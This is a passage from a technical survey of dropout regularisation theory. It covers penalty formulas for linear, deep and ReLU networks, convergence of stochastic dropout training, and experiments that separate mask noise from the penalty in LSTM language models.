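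Film-rating data fit this dependence on width. Arora and colleagues studied matrix completion, the task of predicting a matrix's missing entries from its known ones. Averaged over which entries are observed, the smallest penalty for a given matrix is again κ/r times a squared nuclear norm. Before taking the norm, one multiplies each row and column by the square root of its probability of being sampled, so active users and popular films count for more. They trained on MovieLens, which has 10 million ratings of 11,000 films by 72,000 users, with keep probabilities between 0.6 and 0.9. The last column below is computed from their results.

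| Columns r | Best q | Test error with dropout | Best test error without dropout | κ/r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.9 | 0.781 | 0.794 | 0.0037 |
| 70 | 0.7 | 0.776 | 0.790 | 0.0061 |
| 110 | 0.7 | 0.774 | 0.787 | 0.0039 |
| 150 | 0.6 | 0.772 | 0.786 | 0.0044 |
| 190 | 0.6 | 0.772 | 0.784 | 0.0035 |

Wider factorisations did best with stronger dropout, and the best κ/r stayed within a factor of two while the width grew more than sixfold. The evidence is rough, because Arora and colleagues tried only four values of q, and a value below 0.6 might have worked better for the two widest models. The comparison gives training without dropout an advantage, because its figures come from stopping each run at the step with the lowest test error. Without early stopping, its error ranged from 0.804 to 0.847 and rose with width.

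### Deeper linear networks

When dropout acts on several layers, the multipliers along each path multiply together. In a chain of k hidden layers with one unit each, the output includes the product of k multipliers, which has variance (1 + κ)ᵏ − 1. At q = 0.5, the variance is 1 for one layer, 3 for two and 31 for five.

Mianjy and Arora (2019), in *On Dropout and Nuclear Norm Regularization*, derived the exact penalty for deep linear networks of any width. It is a sum of terms in κ, κ², and so on up to κᵏ, where each power counts how many layers' noise the term combines. For uncorrelated inputs with mean square 1, the term in κᵏ is the squared path norm of the whole network. They also proved that

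R ≥ ν‖M‖∗², with ν = (1 + κ/d₁)(1 + κ/d₂)…(1 + κ/dₖ) − 1,

where dᵢ is the width of hidden layer i. (They write ν as a sum, which multiplies out to this product.) Depth therefore strengthens the penalty and width weakens it. Five hidden layers at q = 0.5 give ν of about 1.49 if each has 5 units, but only 0.051 if each has 100.

The bound ν‖M‖∗² is also the largest convex function of M that never exceeds the smallest penalty with which the network can compute M (its convex envelope). If the bound always equalled this smallest penalty, finding the best M would be a convex problem with a known solution. A network's penalty equals the bound exactly when the network is equalised, in a sense that extends the earlier definition to paths through several layers. A network with one hidden layer can always be equalised without changing M. For deeper networks, Mianjy and Arora proved this only for matrices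 of rank one and left the general case open.

The theorem on the global minimum is limited because it requires the gap between the two largest singular values, σ₁ − σ₂, to be at least σ₂/ν, which makes the penalty strong enough to remove every direction except the first. For diag(3, 1) and two hidden layers of two units each, this condition holds at any q up to about 0.69. At q = 0.5 the minimum is diag(4/3, 0), compared with diag(2, 0) for one hidden layer. The theorem always applies to networks with a single output, but for those the result is only a rescaling. It does not cover the more useful case in which moderate dropout keeps several directions and removes the rest.

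### ReLU networks and a generalisation bound

For ReLU hidden units, the formula R = κ Σⱼ aⱼ²‖uⱼ‖² still holds exactly. If the inputs are uncorrelated with mean square 1 and their distribution is symmetric around zero, the mean square of a ReLU unit's output is half that of its input, so on average over the data R is half of κ times the squared path norm. This relation need not hold for other inputs. Arora and colleagues prove that a unit can have arbitrarily large weights and still have a small penalty if the weights point in a direction in which the inputs hardly vary. Earlier generalisation bounds for dropout assumed a limit on the size of the weights, and this example shows that dropout does not impose one.

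They therefore bound the gap between training and test error using the signals themselves. For a network with one output, let α be an upper limit on Σⱼ |uⱼ|aⱼ, with the aⱼ now averaged over the whole data distribution instead of the training set. With the corresponding average of R, this sum is at most √(rR/κ), so a small penalty at a given width and q implies a small α. With high probability, the squared error on new data exceeds the training error by no more than roughly

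16α√(d/(βn)),

plus a term that falls as 1/√n. Here n is the number of training examples and d is the number of independent input dimensions. The examples must be independent draws from one distribution, the labels must lie between −1 and 1, and one clips the predictions to the same range.

The number β comes from a further assumption that Arora and colleagues call retentiveness. For every possible weight vector, a ReLU unit must preserve at least a fraction β of the mean square of its input, where β is positive and at most 1/2. Raw images violate this assumption because pixel values are never negative, so a unit with only negative weights would always output zero. Arora and colleagues therefore multiply each training image by +1 or −1 at random, which removes β from the bound but increases the constants. In their tests on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (a similar set of clothing images), the sign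 changes did not affect the trained networks' performance.

The bound is too loose to guarantee anything at this scale. With 784 independent inputs, 12,000 examples, α = 1 and the best possible β, its main term is about 5.8, while the squared error of a clipped prediction cannot exceed 4. α cannot be much smaller, because a network needs an α of about 1 or more to predict labels of −1 and 1 accurately.

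The quantity α/√n may still correctly rank networks by the gap between their training and test error. Arora and colleagues trained networks to tell the digits 4 and 7 apart, and all of them classified the training set perfectly. Networks with smaller values of α/√n had smaller gaps, and higher dropout rates reduced the gap at every width. Higher dropout rates also spread the contributions |uⱼ|aⱼ more evenly over the hidden units, which is how Arora and colleagues measure the absence of co-adaptation. However, training without dropout also made the contributions more even, and a given dropout rate had less effect in wider networks.

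Their bound for matrix completion is similar. For n ratings from d users, with no more films than users, the gap is about 8√(2α d ln d/n), where α is now the limit on the squared weighted nuclear norm. The bound assumes that no user or film is too rare in the sample and that training has found a minimum of the expected dropout loss.

### Masks inside a deep non-linear network

The variance formula does not hold in general when non-linear layers follow the masks. Wei and colleagues therefore took the second-order expansion that Wager and colleagues had used for logistic regression and extended it to neural networks.

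Let h be the layer on which the masks act, F(h) the output that the layers above compute from it, and ℓ the loss. A mask changes hⱼ by δⱼ = (mⱼ − 1)hⱼ, which has mean 0 and variance κhⱼ². To second order in these changes,

ℓ(F(h + δ)) ≈ ℓ(F(h)) + Σⱼ gⱼδⱼ + ½ Σⱼₖ Hⱼₖδⱼδₖ,

where gⱼ and Hⱼₖ are the first and second derivatives of the loss with respect to the hidden units. Averaging over masks removes the first-order terms. It also removes every second-order term with j ≠ k, since the multipliers are independent. What is left is

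R ≈ ½κ Σⱼ Hⱼⱼhⱼ².

By the chain rule, Hⱼⱼ has two parts:

Hⱼⱼ = JⱼᵀBJⱼ + Σ꜀ (∂ℓ/∂F꜀)(∂²F꜀/∂hⱼ²).

The vector Jⱼ contains the slope of each output F꜀ with respect to hⱼ, and is one column of the network's Jacobian. The matrix B contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. Wei and colleagues keep only the first part, so the approximate penalty for one example is

R ≈ ½κ Σⱼ hⱼ² JⱼᵀBJⱼ.

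A unit therefore adds a lot to the penalty if it is strongly active, the outputs are sensitive to it, and the loss is strongly curved in the direction the outputs would move. With the squared loss, B is twice the identity matrix. If, in addition, the masks act on the last hidden layer, Jⱼ is uⱼ, and the formula reduces to the exact penalty given above.

For softmax classification with the usual cross-entropy loss, which extends the logistic loss to several classes, JⱼᵀBJⱼ is the variance of the slopes across classes, with each class weighted by its predicted probability. A unit that raises all the class scores equally adds nothing to the penalty, because the probabilities stay the same. With two classes the formula contains the factor π(1 − π), so confident predictions again get a smaller penalty. In a language model, where the classes are possible next words, the words that affect the penalty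 most are those with predicted probabilities well away from 0 and 1.

If several layers have masks, their approximate penalties add up, because the masks of different layers are independent. The sum ignores how noise compounds across layers. In the chain of five linear layers with one unit each, the approximate penalty at q = 0.5 is proportional to 5 and the exact penalty to 31. In an equalised network with 100 units per layer, the figures are 0.050 and 0.051, so the omission matters much less when layers are wide.

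### What the approximation leaves out

The second part of Hⱼⱼ is the slope of the loss times the curvature of the network. Wei and colleagues drop it because it can be negative, which would make it a poor regulariser, and because earlier experiments suggested that it matters less. With the squared loss, it is also small wherever the network fits the data well, since the slope of the loss is then close to zero. This argument is weaker early in training, when the network does not yet fit the data well.

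In ReLU networks, the part omitted from the approximation is zero almost everywhere, because the output is piecewise linear in h. The curvature is at the kinks where units switch on or off, which an expansion around one point misses. For example, suppose a single ReLU unit has inputs 2 and −1 and all weights equal to 1, with dropout on the inputs at q = 0.5. The full network outputs 1, and the four equally likely masks give 2, 4, 0 and 0. For the squared loss with target y, the exact dropout penalty is 4 − y, while the approximation is 5 for every target. The exact penalty is 3 at y = 1, where the full network has no error, and −4 at y = 8.

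As in logistic regression, the expansion also assumes small changes, but strong dropout causes large ones. Wei and colleagues reply that the next layer adds up many units, so much of the noise cancels. If 100 units contribute equally and with the same sign, the noise in their sum at q = 0.5 is a tenth of the sum. But when positive and negative contributions largely cancel, the sum is small and the noise can be as large as before. Their argument therefore depends on how well the weights align with the hidden units' outputs.

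To check the approximation, Wei and colleagues measured the penalty in an LSTM, a recurrent network for text, trained at q = 0.5 on the Penn Treebank, a collection of about 890,000 words and other tokens. The exact penalty averaged 0.053 and the approximation fell short by 0.009, so it captured more than 80 per cent of the penalty. This is encouraging for such a high dropout rate, but it covers only one network, and averaging over examples may hide errors in opposite directions. Wei and colleagues also trained language models with this penalty in place of masks, but those experiments also depend on the mask noise.

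### From a minimum to a training run

Most of these theorems describe the minima of the expected dropout loss, or networks with a small penalty, but don't show that training finds them. Even in linear networks the expected dropout loss is not convex in the weights, so a run could settle somewhere else. Mianjy and Arora make the assumption explicit by saying that dropout "succeeds" if it returns an approximate minimiser, and then ask what such a minimiser looks like.

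For linear networks with tied weights, in which uⱼ = vⱼ for every hidden unit, Mianjy and colleagues prove that every local minimum is equalised at any dropout rate. If κ is also below rσᵣ/(σ₁ + … + σᵣ − rσᵣ), where σᵣ is the r-th singular value of M₀, every local minimum is global and every saddle point has a direction in which the loss curves downwards. Gradient methods can escape along such directions. For diag(3, 1) and two hidden units, the condition is q > 0.5, the same range in which the minimum still has rank two. If the network has more hidden units than the rank of M₀, σᵣ is zero and no dropout rate meets the condition. The guarantee therefore excludes the cases in which dropout lowers the rank.

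Small experiments suggest that training often reaches the minimum of the expected dropout loss. Mianjy and colleagues trained linear networks with 80 inputs, 120 outputs and 20 or 80 hidden units, at keep probabilities between 0.5 and 0.91. Averaged over 50 runs, the expected dropout loss approached its theoretical minimum and the hidden units became equally strong. Mianjy and Arora found that a network with five hidden layers and one output soon became nearly equalised and remained so. In deep networks with several outputs, dropout shrank the singular values and removed some of them, but it shrank the remaining ones by unequal amounts, whereas a nuclear-norm penalty would shrink them equally. Either the true penalty differs from its convex envelope in such networks, or the runs had not reached the minimum.

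Cavazza and colleagues factorised 55,000 MNIST images using factors with 40 columns. The result differed from the theoretical solution by a mean squared error of about 0.001, while the error in reconstructing the images was about 0.01. They also used synthetic data to compare training with random masks to gradient descent on the expected dropout loss, lowering the learning rate during training. The two loss curves agreed on average.

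The falling learning rate matters because the mask noise persists at the minimum in the diag(3, 1) example with q = 0.5, as it did in the earlier two-input example.

*On Convergence and Generalization of Dropout Training* (Mianjy and Arora, 2020) analyses the random updates themselves. It considers very wide ReLU networks with one hidden layer and trains only that layer, using the logistic loss and a fresh example at every step. If the features available at initialisation separate the two classes by a margin γ, then after T steps the misclassification rate on new data, averaged over the run, is of order 1/T, apart from logarithmic factors. The width must grow at least as fast as 1/γ⁶, and a margin of 0.1 requires more than two billion hidden units.

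This theorem concerns an actual training run, but its proof does not use the dropout penalty. The bound is the same for every dropout rate from zero up to a limit set by the margin assumption. The theorem shows that training with random masks can learn such a task, but it does not establish whether the run comes near a minimum of the expected dropout loss.

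## How many steps pass before the averaged loss describes a training run?

The number of steps depends on how long the dropout penalty takes to move the weights, since each step applies only a small multiple of its gradient, and on how long the mask noise takes to average out. In linear regression, one can calculate both times exactly. Theorems about networks cover finite as well as infinite runs, but they rest on strong assumptions.

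### The penalty needs time to act

Take the earlier regression example with correlation 0.8 and q = 0.5, where ordinary least squares ends at the weights (1, 0) and the expected dropout loss has its minimum at about (0.405, 0.238). Suppose that training starts from zero weights and uses half the squared error, which leaves both endpoints where they are. Let η be the learning rate, here 0.0125, and let all training examples share one mask at each step. The step then adds

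η mⱼ(Σᵢ xᵢⱼyᵢ − Σₖ gⱼₖmₖwₖ)

to weight j, where gⱼₖ is the product of features j and k summed over examples, so that gⱼⱼ = sⱼ. This expression is linear in the weights, and each new mask is independent of the current weights. The mean over all possible runs therefore follows gradient descent on half the expected dropout loss exactly, however short the run.

| Steps | Mean weights with dropout | Weights without dropout |
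|---|---|---|
| 20 | (0.186, 0.142) | (0.207, 0.158) |
| 100 | (0.377, 0.247) | (0.559, 0.338) |
| 305 | (0.404, 0.239) | (0.766, 0.233) |
| 2,000 | (0.405, 0.238) | (0.997, 0.003) |

After 20 steps the two methods have similar weights, although their endpoints are far apart. Both weights are about 10 per cent smaller with dropout than with ordinary training. Ordinary training passes through almost the same point between its 17th and 18th steps, so at this stage dropout looks like ordinary training stopped slightly early. Feature 2 has a substantial weight under both methods, and it becomes clear only much later that dropout keeps this weight while ordinary training removes it.

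The slow start arises partly because the penalty's gradient is proportional to the weights. This gradient is zero when the weights are zero, so the first step from there is on average the same with and without dropout. If a run started from large weights, the penalty would affect it immediately.

The other reason is the learning rate, η. Each step multiplies the remaining distance to the endpoint by (1 − η × curvature of the loss), separately for the sum and the difference of the two weights. With dropout, the curvature is 2.8 for the sum and 1.2 for the difference, so the factors are 0.965 and 0.985. In 20 steps, the sum covers 51 per cent of its distance and the difference only 26 per cent. To cover 99 per cent, the sum needs about 130 steps and the difference about 305.

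Without dropout, the difference has a curvature of 0.2 and takes about 1,840 steps. The penalty adds curvature in every direction, so training converges faster, though to a different point. Weaker dropout adds less curvature, so at q = 0.9 the difference takes about 1,180 steps. In general, the slowest direction closes 99 per cent of its gap after about 4.6 / (η × the smallest curvature) steps. Halving the learning rate doubles the number of steps.

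### When the penalty outweighs the noise

Individual runs scatter around the mean. Tracking the variance of the weights step by step gives standard deviations of about 0.033 and 0.026 after 20 steps, when the penalty has shifted the mean weights by only 0.022 and 0.016. Roughly a quarter of dropout runs would therefore end with a larger first weight than ordinary training gives, even though the penalty pushes that weight down. The shift in the first weight first exceeds its standard deviation at about step 26.

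A back-of-envelope estimate, which is not a published theorem, shows what sets this number. Suppose that the weights hardly change over k steps. The penalty pushes the same way every time, so it moves a weight by ηk times the size of its gradient. The mask noise is independent from step to step and partly cancels, so it moves the weight by about η√k times its standard deviation. The two are equal when

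k ≈ (standard deviation of the mask noise / size of the penalty gradient)².

In the example, at the mean weights reached after 10 steps, the first weight has a penalty gradient of 0.108 and mask noise of about 0.72, which gives k ≈ 45. The true value is 26, because the noise shrinks and the penalty grows as the weights grow. The estimate gives only the order of magnitude.

This estimate of k depends on the dropout rate but not on the learning rate, which cancels out. For weak dropout, the penalty gradient is proportional to 1/q − 1 and the noise to its square root, so k is proportional to 1/(1/q − 1). Going from q = 0.5 to q = 0.9 makes k about nine times as large. Drawing a separate mask for each example in a batch, as practitioners commonly do, reduces k. In a batch of 100, it cuts the noise variance, and therefore k, by a factor of about 100. Separate masks don't make the penalty act faster,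 so with large batches a short run may follow the expected dropout loss closely and still end far from its minimum.

### Linear regression at a fixed learning rate

Clara and colleagues analysed the random dropout updates in linear regression without averaging the loss first. They assumed a fixed learning rate, a fixed dataset with independent label noise of variance 1, and one new mask per step for the whole dataset. They used unscaled masks, so the formulas here are converted from theirs.

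Write G for the matrix of the products gⱼₖ, and ‖G‖ for its largest eigenvalue. If η‖G‖ is below q, the distance between the mean weights and the minimum of the expected dropout loss shrinks at every step by a factor of at most

1 − η(1/q − 1) minⱼ sⱼ.

In the example, this bound is 0.9875, close to the true factor of 0.985. The bound holds even when there are more features than examples, because the penalty adds curvature in directions where the data provide none.

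The variance also converges at a geometric rate, but its limit is larger than the variance of the minimum itself, except in special cases such as orthogonal features. In the example, when the mask keeps both features and the second weight is at 0.238, the gradient pulls the first weight towards 0.310. When the mask keeps only feature 1, the gradient pulls that weight towards 0.5, because feature 2 contributes nothing. The minimum at 0.405 is the average of these two targets, so a run at η = 0.0125 keeps fluctuating around the minimum indefinitely, with standard deviations of about 0.015 and 0.026. With orthogonal features, the best value of each weight does not depend on which other features the mask keeps, so every mask gives a zero gradient at the minimum.

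Clara and colleagues bound the extra variance from both sides, for learning rates below a limit that is about 0.015 in the example. From above, it is at most of order

ηq/(1 − q)².

From below, if every feature overlaps with at least one other, it is at least

ηq(1 − q)² · λ · g²/(2‖G‖³)

in every direction, where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of G and g² is the smallest non-zero gⱼₖ² for two different features. The two bounds are far apart when dropout is weak. As q approaches 1 the upper bound goes to infinity, although the true extra variance disappears along with the masks if G is invertible. Both bounds are proportional to the learning rate, which is the more useful result. The total squared distance from the minimum also adds up over all features, so it can be large in a model with many of them even if each weight fluctuates little.

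Lowering the learning rate η therefore reduces the fluctuations but slows convergence. The fluctuations are proportional to √η, and the number of steps needed for the influence of the starting point to fade is proportional to 1/η, so halving the fluctuations takes about four times as many steps. In the example, reducing the learning rate tenfold to 0.00125 lowers the standard deviations to about 0.005 and 0.008, but closing 99 per cent of the gap in the slowest direction then takes about 3,070 steps.

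This extra variance only hurts when the goal is to estimate the weights. Clara and colleagues extend the Gauss–Markov theorem, the classical result that least squares has the lowest variance among linear unbiased estimators. They prove that the minimum of the expected dropout loss has the lowest variance among all estimators that have the same mean and are a linear function of the labels plus a constant. The final weights of a long dropout run have the same mean in the limit, but usually a higher variance.

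Averaging the weights over the whole run removes the extra noise in long runs but can make short runs worse. Clara and colleagues prove that the running average converges to the minimum of the expected dropout loss, with a mean squared error that eventually falls as 1/k. Their bound has a second term, which arises because the early weights stay in the average. It falls as 1/k² but contains the factor 1/η³, so it dominates early in a run with a small learning rate. After 305 steps of the example, the mean of the last weights has closed 99 per cent of the gap in the slowest direction, while the running average has closed only 79 per cent.

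### Masking only the update

Clara and colleagues also studied a variant that they call simplified dropout. It computes the gradient of the full model and only then applies the mask, so a step adds

η mⱼ(Σᵢ xᵢⱼyᵢ − Σₖ gⱼₖwₖ)

to weight j. The only difference from ordinary dropout is that the multiplier mₖ inside the sum is gone. That is enough to remove the regularisation. The mean weights now follow ordinary gradient descent exactly: in the example they are at (0.207, 0.158) after 20 steps and end at (1, 0).

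The noise also disappears if G is invertible and the learning rate is small enough, because the mask now multiplies a gradient that is zero at the least-squares solution. The expected squared distance to that solution then shrinks by at least the factor 1 − ηλ at every step. If G is not invertible, some noise can remain permanently, because the masked updates can push the weights in directions that do not affect the predictions, and no gradient brings them back.

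In linear regression, the penalty comes from masking the features while the model computes its prediction. Updating a random subset of the weights does not change where a long run ends. In networks, the corresponding method is random gradient masking, whose effects are harder to work out.

### What distribution do the weights settle into?

*Asymptotics of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Dropout Regularization in Linear Models* extends these results from means and variances to whole distributions. It also allows larger learning rates, requiring only that

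η‖G‖ < 2q².

In the two-feature example, this condition allows any learning rate η below 0.278, about eighteen times the limit in the variance theorem of Clara and colleagues. In the earlier one-weight example, where almost every run diverged, the learning rate of 0.3 violates the condition because the limit for that loss is 0.25.

Under this condition, two runs that start from different weights but draw the same masks approach each other at a geometric rate. The influence of the starting weights therefore dies out, and the distribution of the weights converges to a single stationary distribution. The weights keep moving, but the probability of finding them in any given region stops changing. Without dropout, the two runs would not converge in this way when there are more features than examples, because the gradient would never reduce the differences between their weights in directions that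 the data do not constrain.

The fluctuations are again of order √η. If every feature overlaps with another, the deviation from the minimum divided by √η approaches a normal distribution as the learning rate η goes to zero. At a fixed learning rate, the running average also has a normal limit, with deviations of order 1/√k. A stronger theorem approximates the entire path of the running sums by Brownian motion, the standard model of a continuous random walk. The paper then extends the approach to stochastic gradient descent with a fresh training example at every step, where the permitted learning rate depends on the distribution of the data.

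These limits give confidence intervals for the averaged weights that can be computed during training, and in simulations with large samples the intervals had nearly the intended coverage. The geometric bound holds at every step, but the normal approximations are limiting results that don't establish how long a run must be before they become accurate.

### The same question in a network with one hidden layer

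In a network, the mean weights no longer follow gradient descent on the expected dropout loss exactly, because a step is nonlinear in the weights. Senen-Cerda and Sanders (2020), in *Asymptotic convergence rate of Dropout on shallow linear neural networks*, avoided this difficulty by studying gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) on the expected loss. They assumed that a real run follows the flow and considered linear networks with one hidden layer and inputs rescaled to be uncorrelated. Their main theorem also requires the flow to start close to a minimum.

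For a single output, their result has a simple form. With mean-one masks, the distance to the nearest minimum falls roughly as e^(−ωt), where t is the learning rate times the number of steps and

ω = 2κσ₁/(r + κ), with κ = 1/q − 1.

Here r is the number of hidden units and σ₁ is the length of the least-squares weight vector. In simulations that started near a minimum, the measured rates varied with r as the formula predicts.

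In wide networks the rate falls as 1/r, so the penalty can act very slowly. With σ₁ = 1, q = 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.0125, closing 99 per cent of the distance takes about 2,000 steps with 10 hidden units and about 18,600 with 100. A direct calculation from the same loss gives a rate of 4σ₁ for the overall scale of the prediction, which therefore settles in about 90 steps at any width. During the remaining steps, the penalty rearranges the hidden units without changing what the network computes.

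Near a minimum, a run can reach the right predictions long before its hidden units become equally strong. This affects how to interpret the previous section's results on equalised networks. Someone who checks only the weights in the meantime could conclude that the averaged theory has failed, even though the run's predictions agree well with it.

### Guarantees for random updates in deeper networks

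Senen–Cerda and Sanders (2025) connect random runs to the flow in *Almost Sure Convergence of Dropout Algorithms for Neural Networks*. They prove that the weights of a dropout run converge, with probability 1, to a set of stationary points of the expected dropout loss, or to a single such point under further technical conditions. The theorem covers networks of any depth trained on the squared loss, provided they have no biases (constants added to the input of a unit) and use smooth activation functions, which rules out ReLU but allows close approximations to it. The algorithm must also keep the weights within a bounded region, and a stationary point on the boundary of that region may not be a stationary point of the unconstrained loss.

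The learning rates must fall to zero, slowly enough for their sum to be infinite but fast enough for the sum of their squares to be finite. A learning rate proportional to 1/k at step k meets these conditions, unlike a constant one. The persistent fluctuations in linear regression show that some condition of this kind is necessary. The theorem does not specify how many steps are needed, and a stationary point may not be a minimum.

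Their next result does cover a run of T steps, assuming that the loss and its gradient are bounded, the gradient changes smoothly and the weights stay bounded. With a suitable constant learning rate, the smallest expected squared gradient of the expected dropout loss along the run is at most of order 1/√T. So in a long run the gradient is small in expectation at some step, though not necessarily the last.

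How q affects this guarantee depends on how the masks are scaled. With unscaled masks, very strong dropout makes a small gradient easier to reach, but only because the expected dropout loss becomes nearly flat. Senen–Cerda and Sanders caution that this doesn't make good weights easier to find. With mean-one masks, the bound grows as q falls. The bound is also very loose for large models. If the other constants stay the same, the sufficient number of steps grows as the cube of the number of weights, which is a factor of 10¹⁸ for a million weights.

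Mianjy and Arora proved a more concrete theorem for wide ReLU networks in 2020. Its error bound after T steps is of order 1/T, so reaching an error of ε takes about 1/ε steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. The result requires lazy training, in which the hidden layer is so wide that each unit's weights barely move from their random starting values and the network behaves almost like a linear model with fixed random features. The classes must also stay separated by a margin γ even after masking. A cap limits each unit's incoming weights, although a typical run never reaches it.

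For γ = 0.1 and the largest learning rate that the theorem allows, their bound guarantees an average error below 10 per cent only after more than 100 million steps, in a network with about 5 × 10¹⁵ hidden units. These numbers are far too large for the bound to predict the length of a practical run.

The dropout rate does not appear in the bound because a margin that holds at one keep probability also holds at every higher one, but it affects the bound indirectly through the margin γ. Mianjy and Arora define γ with unscaled masks, which multiply the average feature by the keep probability q, so the largest possible margin on a dataset is proportional to q. Since the bound on T grows as 1/γ², halving q roughly quadruples the guaranteed number of steps.

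They also prove that the thinned networks drawn during training have an average error of order 1/T, although each has only about a fraction q of the hidden units. They tested this on MNIST using convolutional networks with dropout on the top hidden layer, and varied that layer's width from 100 to 250,000 units. The thinned networks were comparable in accuracy to the full network, though the gaps were larger at small widths and high dropout rates. A run can therefore train the thinned networks well in finite time, whether or not it has come near the minimum of the expected dropout loss.

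### Depth, and masks that cut every path

With many dropout layers, a weight may rarely receive a useful gradient. In a chain of L hidden layers with one unit each, a signal gets through only if every unit survives, which has probability qᴸ. If the masks are unscaled and the units are linear, the gradient of the expected dropout loss is exactly qᴸ times the ordinary gradient. At q = 0.5 and ten layers, this factor is 1/1,024, so training at the same small learning rate takes about a thousand times as many steps.

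Senen-Cerda and Sanders prove a convergence bound with the same factor qᴸ for tree-shaped linear networks, where only one path leads from the input to each output. The bound applies to deterministic gradient descent on the expected dropout loss, from suitably chosen initial weights. They found no such exponential slowdown in their experiments on wide non-linear networks with a few dropout layers. This is probably because many paths pass through each weight in a wide network, so some of them usually survive dropout.

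Devlin and Sanders (2025), in *Dropout Neural Network Training Viewed from a Percolation Perspective*, worked out how wide a network has to be for this. Percolation theory studies whether a path survives across a structure after random parts of it have been removed. In a fully connected network with L hidden layers of W units, dropout cuts every path only if it switches off an entire layer. The probability that at least one path survives is therefore

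(1 − (1 − q)ᵂ)ᴸ.

With q = 0.5 and three units per layer, at least one path survives in about 7 per cent of steps if there are 20 hidden layers, but in only one step in 630,000 if there are 100. With ten units per layer, the probability for 100 layers rises to 91 per cent. In a very deep network with L hidden layers, at least one path almost always survives if the width is well above ln L/ln(1/(1 − q)), and almost never if it is well below. At q = 0.5, this critical width is about 7 units for 100 layers and 20 for a million.

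When no path from input to output survives dropout, the output does not depend on the input. If the network also has no biases and its activation functions map zero to zero, the gradient is zero and the step changes nothing. For such networks, Devlin and Sanders prove that the expected distance between the final and initial weights is at most a constant times the probability that a path survives times the sum of the learning rates, if the average gradient size is bounded. For a fixed width, the number of steps needed to move the weights a given distance grows exponentially with depth if the learning rate is constant, and doubly exponentially if the learning rate falls as 1/k, where k is the step number. For networks with biases, which can still change when no path survives, they offer only a heuristic argument.

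These results are consistent with the convergence theorem of Senen–Cerda and Sanders, which applies to a fixed network as the run length goes to infinity. An infinite run contains infinitely many useful masks, however rare they are. But if a narrow network gets deeper while the run length stays fixed, the weights hardly leave their starting point. Devlin and Sanders therefore ask how fast the run length must grow with the size of the network, and their bound gives a minimum that may not be enough for successful training.

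They leave open whether the effect occurs in practical architectures. Their formula suggests that it does not occur in ordinary fully connected layers. With 100 layers of 100 units each and q = 0.5, a mask cuts every path about once in 10²⁸ steps.

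## Does the noise that averaging removes regularise by itself?

Mask noise clearly improved results beyond what the dropout penalty achieved in small language models, but it added almost nothing in small image classifiers. The penalty accounted for most of dropout's benefit in both.

### Averaging several masks at each step

Isolating the effect of the noise requires changing it without changing the expected dropout loss. Wei and colleagues did this in 2020 by drawing k masks for every training example and averaging the k gradients. The average has the same mean as a single gradient, so the penalty is unchanged. Because the masks are independent, averaging divides the covariance matrix of the mask noise by k. Ordinary dropout has k = 1, and with a very large k, training approaches descent on the expected dropout loss.

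The earlier example with one weight shows the effect. At w = 2 the gradient is 8 or 0 with equal probability, so its mean is 4 and its variance is 16. The average of four such gradients still has a mean of 4, but its variance is 4.

Wei and colleagues trained LSTMs at q = 0.6 on the Penn Treebank and on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles with about 2.1 million tokens. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 100 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between 100 equally likely words, so lower is better. These are the best values on validation data:

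| Training method | Penn Treebank | WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|
| No dropout | 122.16 | 144.12 |
| Best L2 penalty | 112.04 | 137.50 |
| Dropout, k = 32 | 89.12 | 98.10 |
| Dropout, k = 8 | 83.82 | 95.91 |
| Dropout, k = 1 | 73.76 | 90.97 |

Removing noise made the models worse on both datasets, but dropout with 32 masks still kept 68 per cent of the improvement in perplexity on the Penn Treebank and 87 per cent on WikiText-2. The penalty therefore accounts for most of the improvement. The table has no run with the noise but without the penalty, so it shows only what the noise adds when the penalty is present.

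### Putting the noise back

If the missing noise explains the worse results, restoring it should repair them. The exact mask noise is too expensive to compute, because it requires the gradient averaged over all masks. Wei and colleagues instead drew two more masks, m₁ and m₂, and took the difference

∇L(w, m₁) − ∇L(w, m₂).

The difference between two independent single-mask gradients has mean zero, because the average gradient cancels, and twice the covariance of the mask noise. Averaging over k masks removes a fraction 1 − 1/k of the original covariance. Multiplying the difference by √(½(1 − 1/k)) and adding it to the averaged gradient restores the covariance that was removed. In the one-weight example, the difference is 8, −8 or 0 and has a variance of 32. For k = 4, the scaled difference has a variance of 12, which adds to the 4 left after averaging to give the original 16.

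With k = 4, the added noise brought validation performance back to that of ordinary dropout on both datasets. This is good evidence that the noise itself regularises, at least with the settings Wei and colleagues used.

Those settings complicate the explanation. The learning rate was 30, and the training code clipped gradients, shortening any longer than 0.35 to that length. Noisy gradients tend to be longer, so clipping shortens them more. Two methods with the same average gradient can therefore take different average steps, and some of the benefit of noise may come from that difference. Wei and colleagues also kept the default settings of existing LSTM code at every k, and a learning rate chosen for k = 32 might have narrowed the gap.

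### Formulas in place of masks

Wei and colleagues then replaced both effects with formulas. For the penalty they used the second-order approximation described earlier. The noise formula comes from the first-order terms of the same expansion, which matter only for a single mask. Their gradient with respect to the weights is

∇ Σⱼ gⱼ(mⱼ − 1)hⱼ,

where hⱼ is the output of hidden unit j and gⱼ is the slope of the loss with respect to it. In practice, Wei and colleagues replaced mⱼ − 1 with √κ or −√κ at random, where κ = 1/q − 1, which gives the same variance.

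| Training method | Penn Treebank | WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dropout | 73.76 | 90.97 |
| Dropout, k = 8, plus noise formula | 74.49 | 90.87 |
| Penalty formula alone | 84.52 | 92.26 |
| Penalty formula plus noise formula | 72.99 | 84.57 |

Noise generated from the formula almost exactly made up for the noise lost by averaging over eight masks. The formula is designed to match only the covariance, so other properties of the noise distribution seem to matter little in these models.

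The penalty formula is a less accurate approximation. If it matched the true penalty, it should do about as well as dropout with very many masks, yet it beat dropout with 32 masks by 4.6 points on the Penn Treebank and 5.8 on WikiText-2. This may be because Wei and colleagues used a coefficient of 2/3, which is κ at q = 0.6 and twice the κ/2 that the expansion gives. Together, the two formulas can effectively replace dropout in LSTMs, but this does not confirm that the penalty formula is accurate. They are also slow, with a runtime overhead of seven to eight times per step.

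One variant of the penalty, tested on the Penn Treebank, replaced the curvature of the loss with its squared gradients. Alone, the variant did as well as the original penalty, with a perplexity of 84.06. With the noise formula added to each, the variant reached only 79.54, compared with 72.99 for the original. The noise formula also depends on the gradients of the loss, so the variant and the noise may partly have the same effect.

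### The effect disappears on a larger dataset

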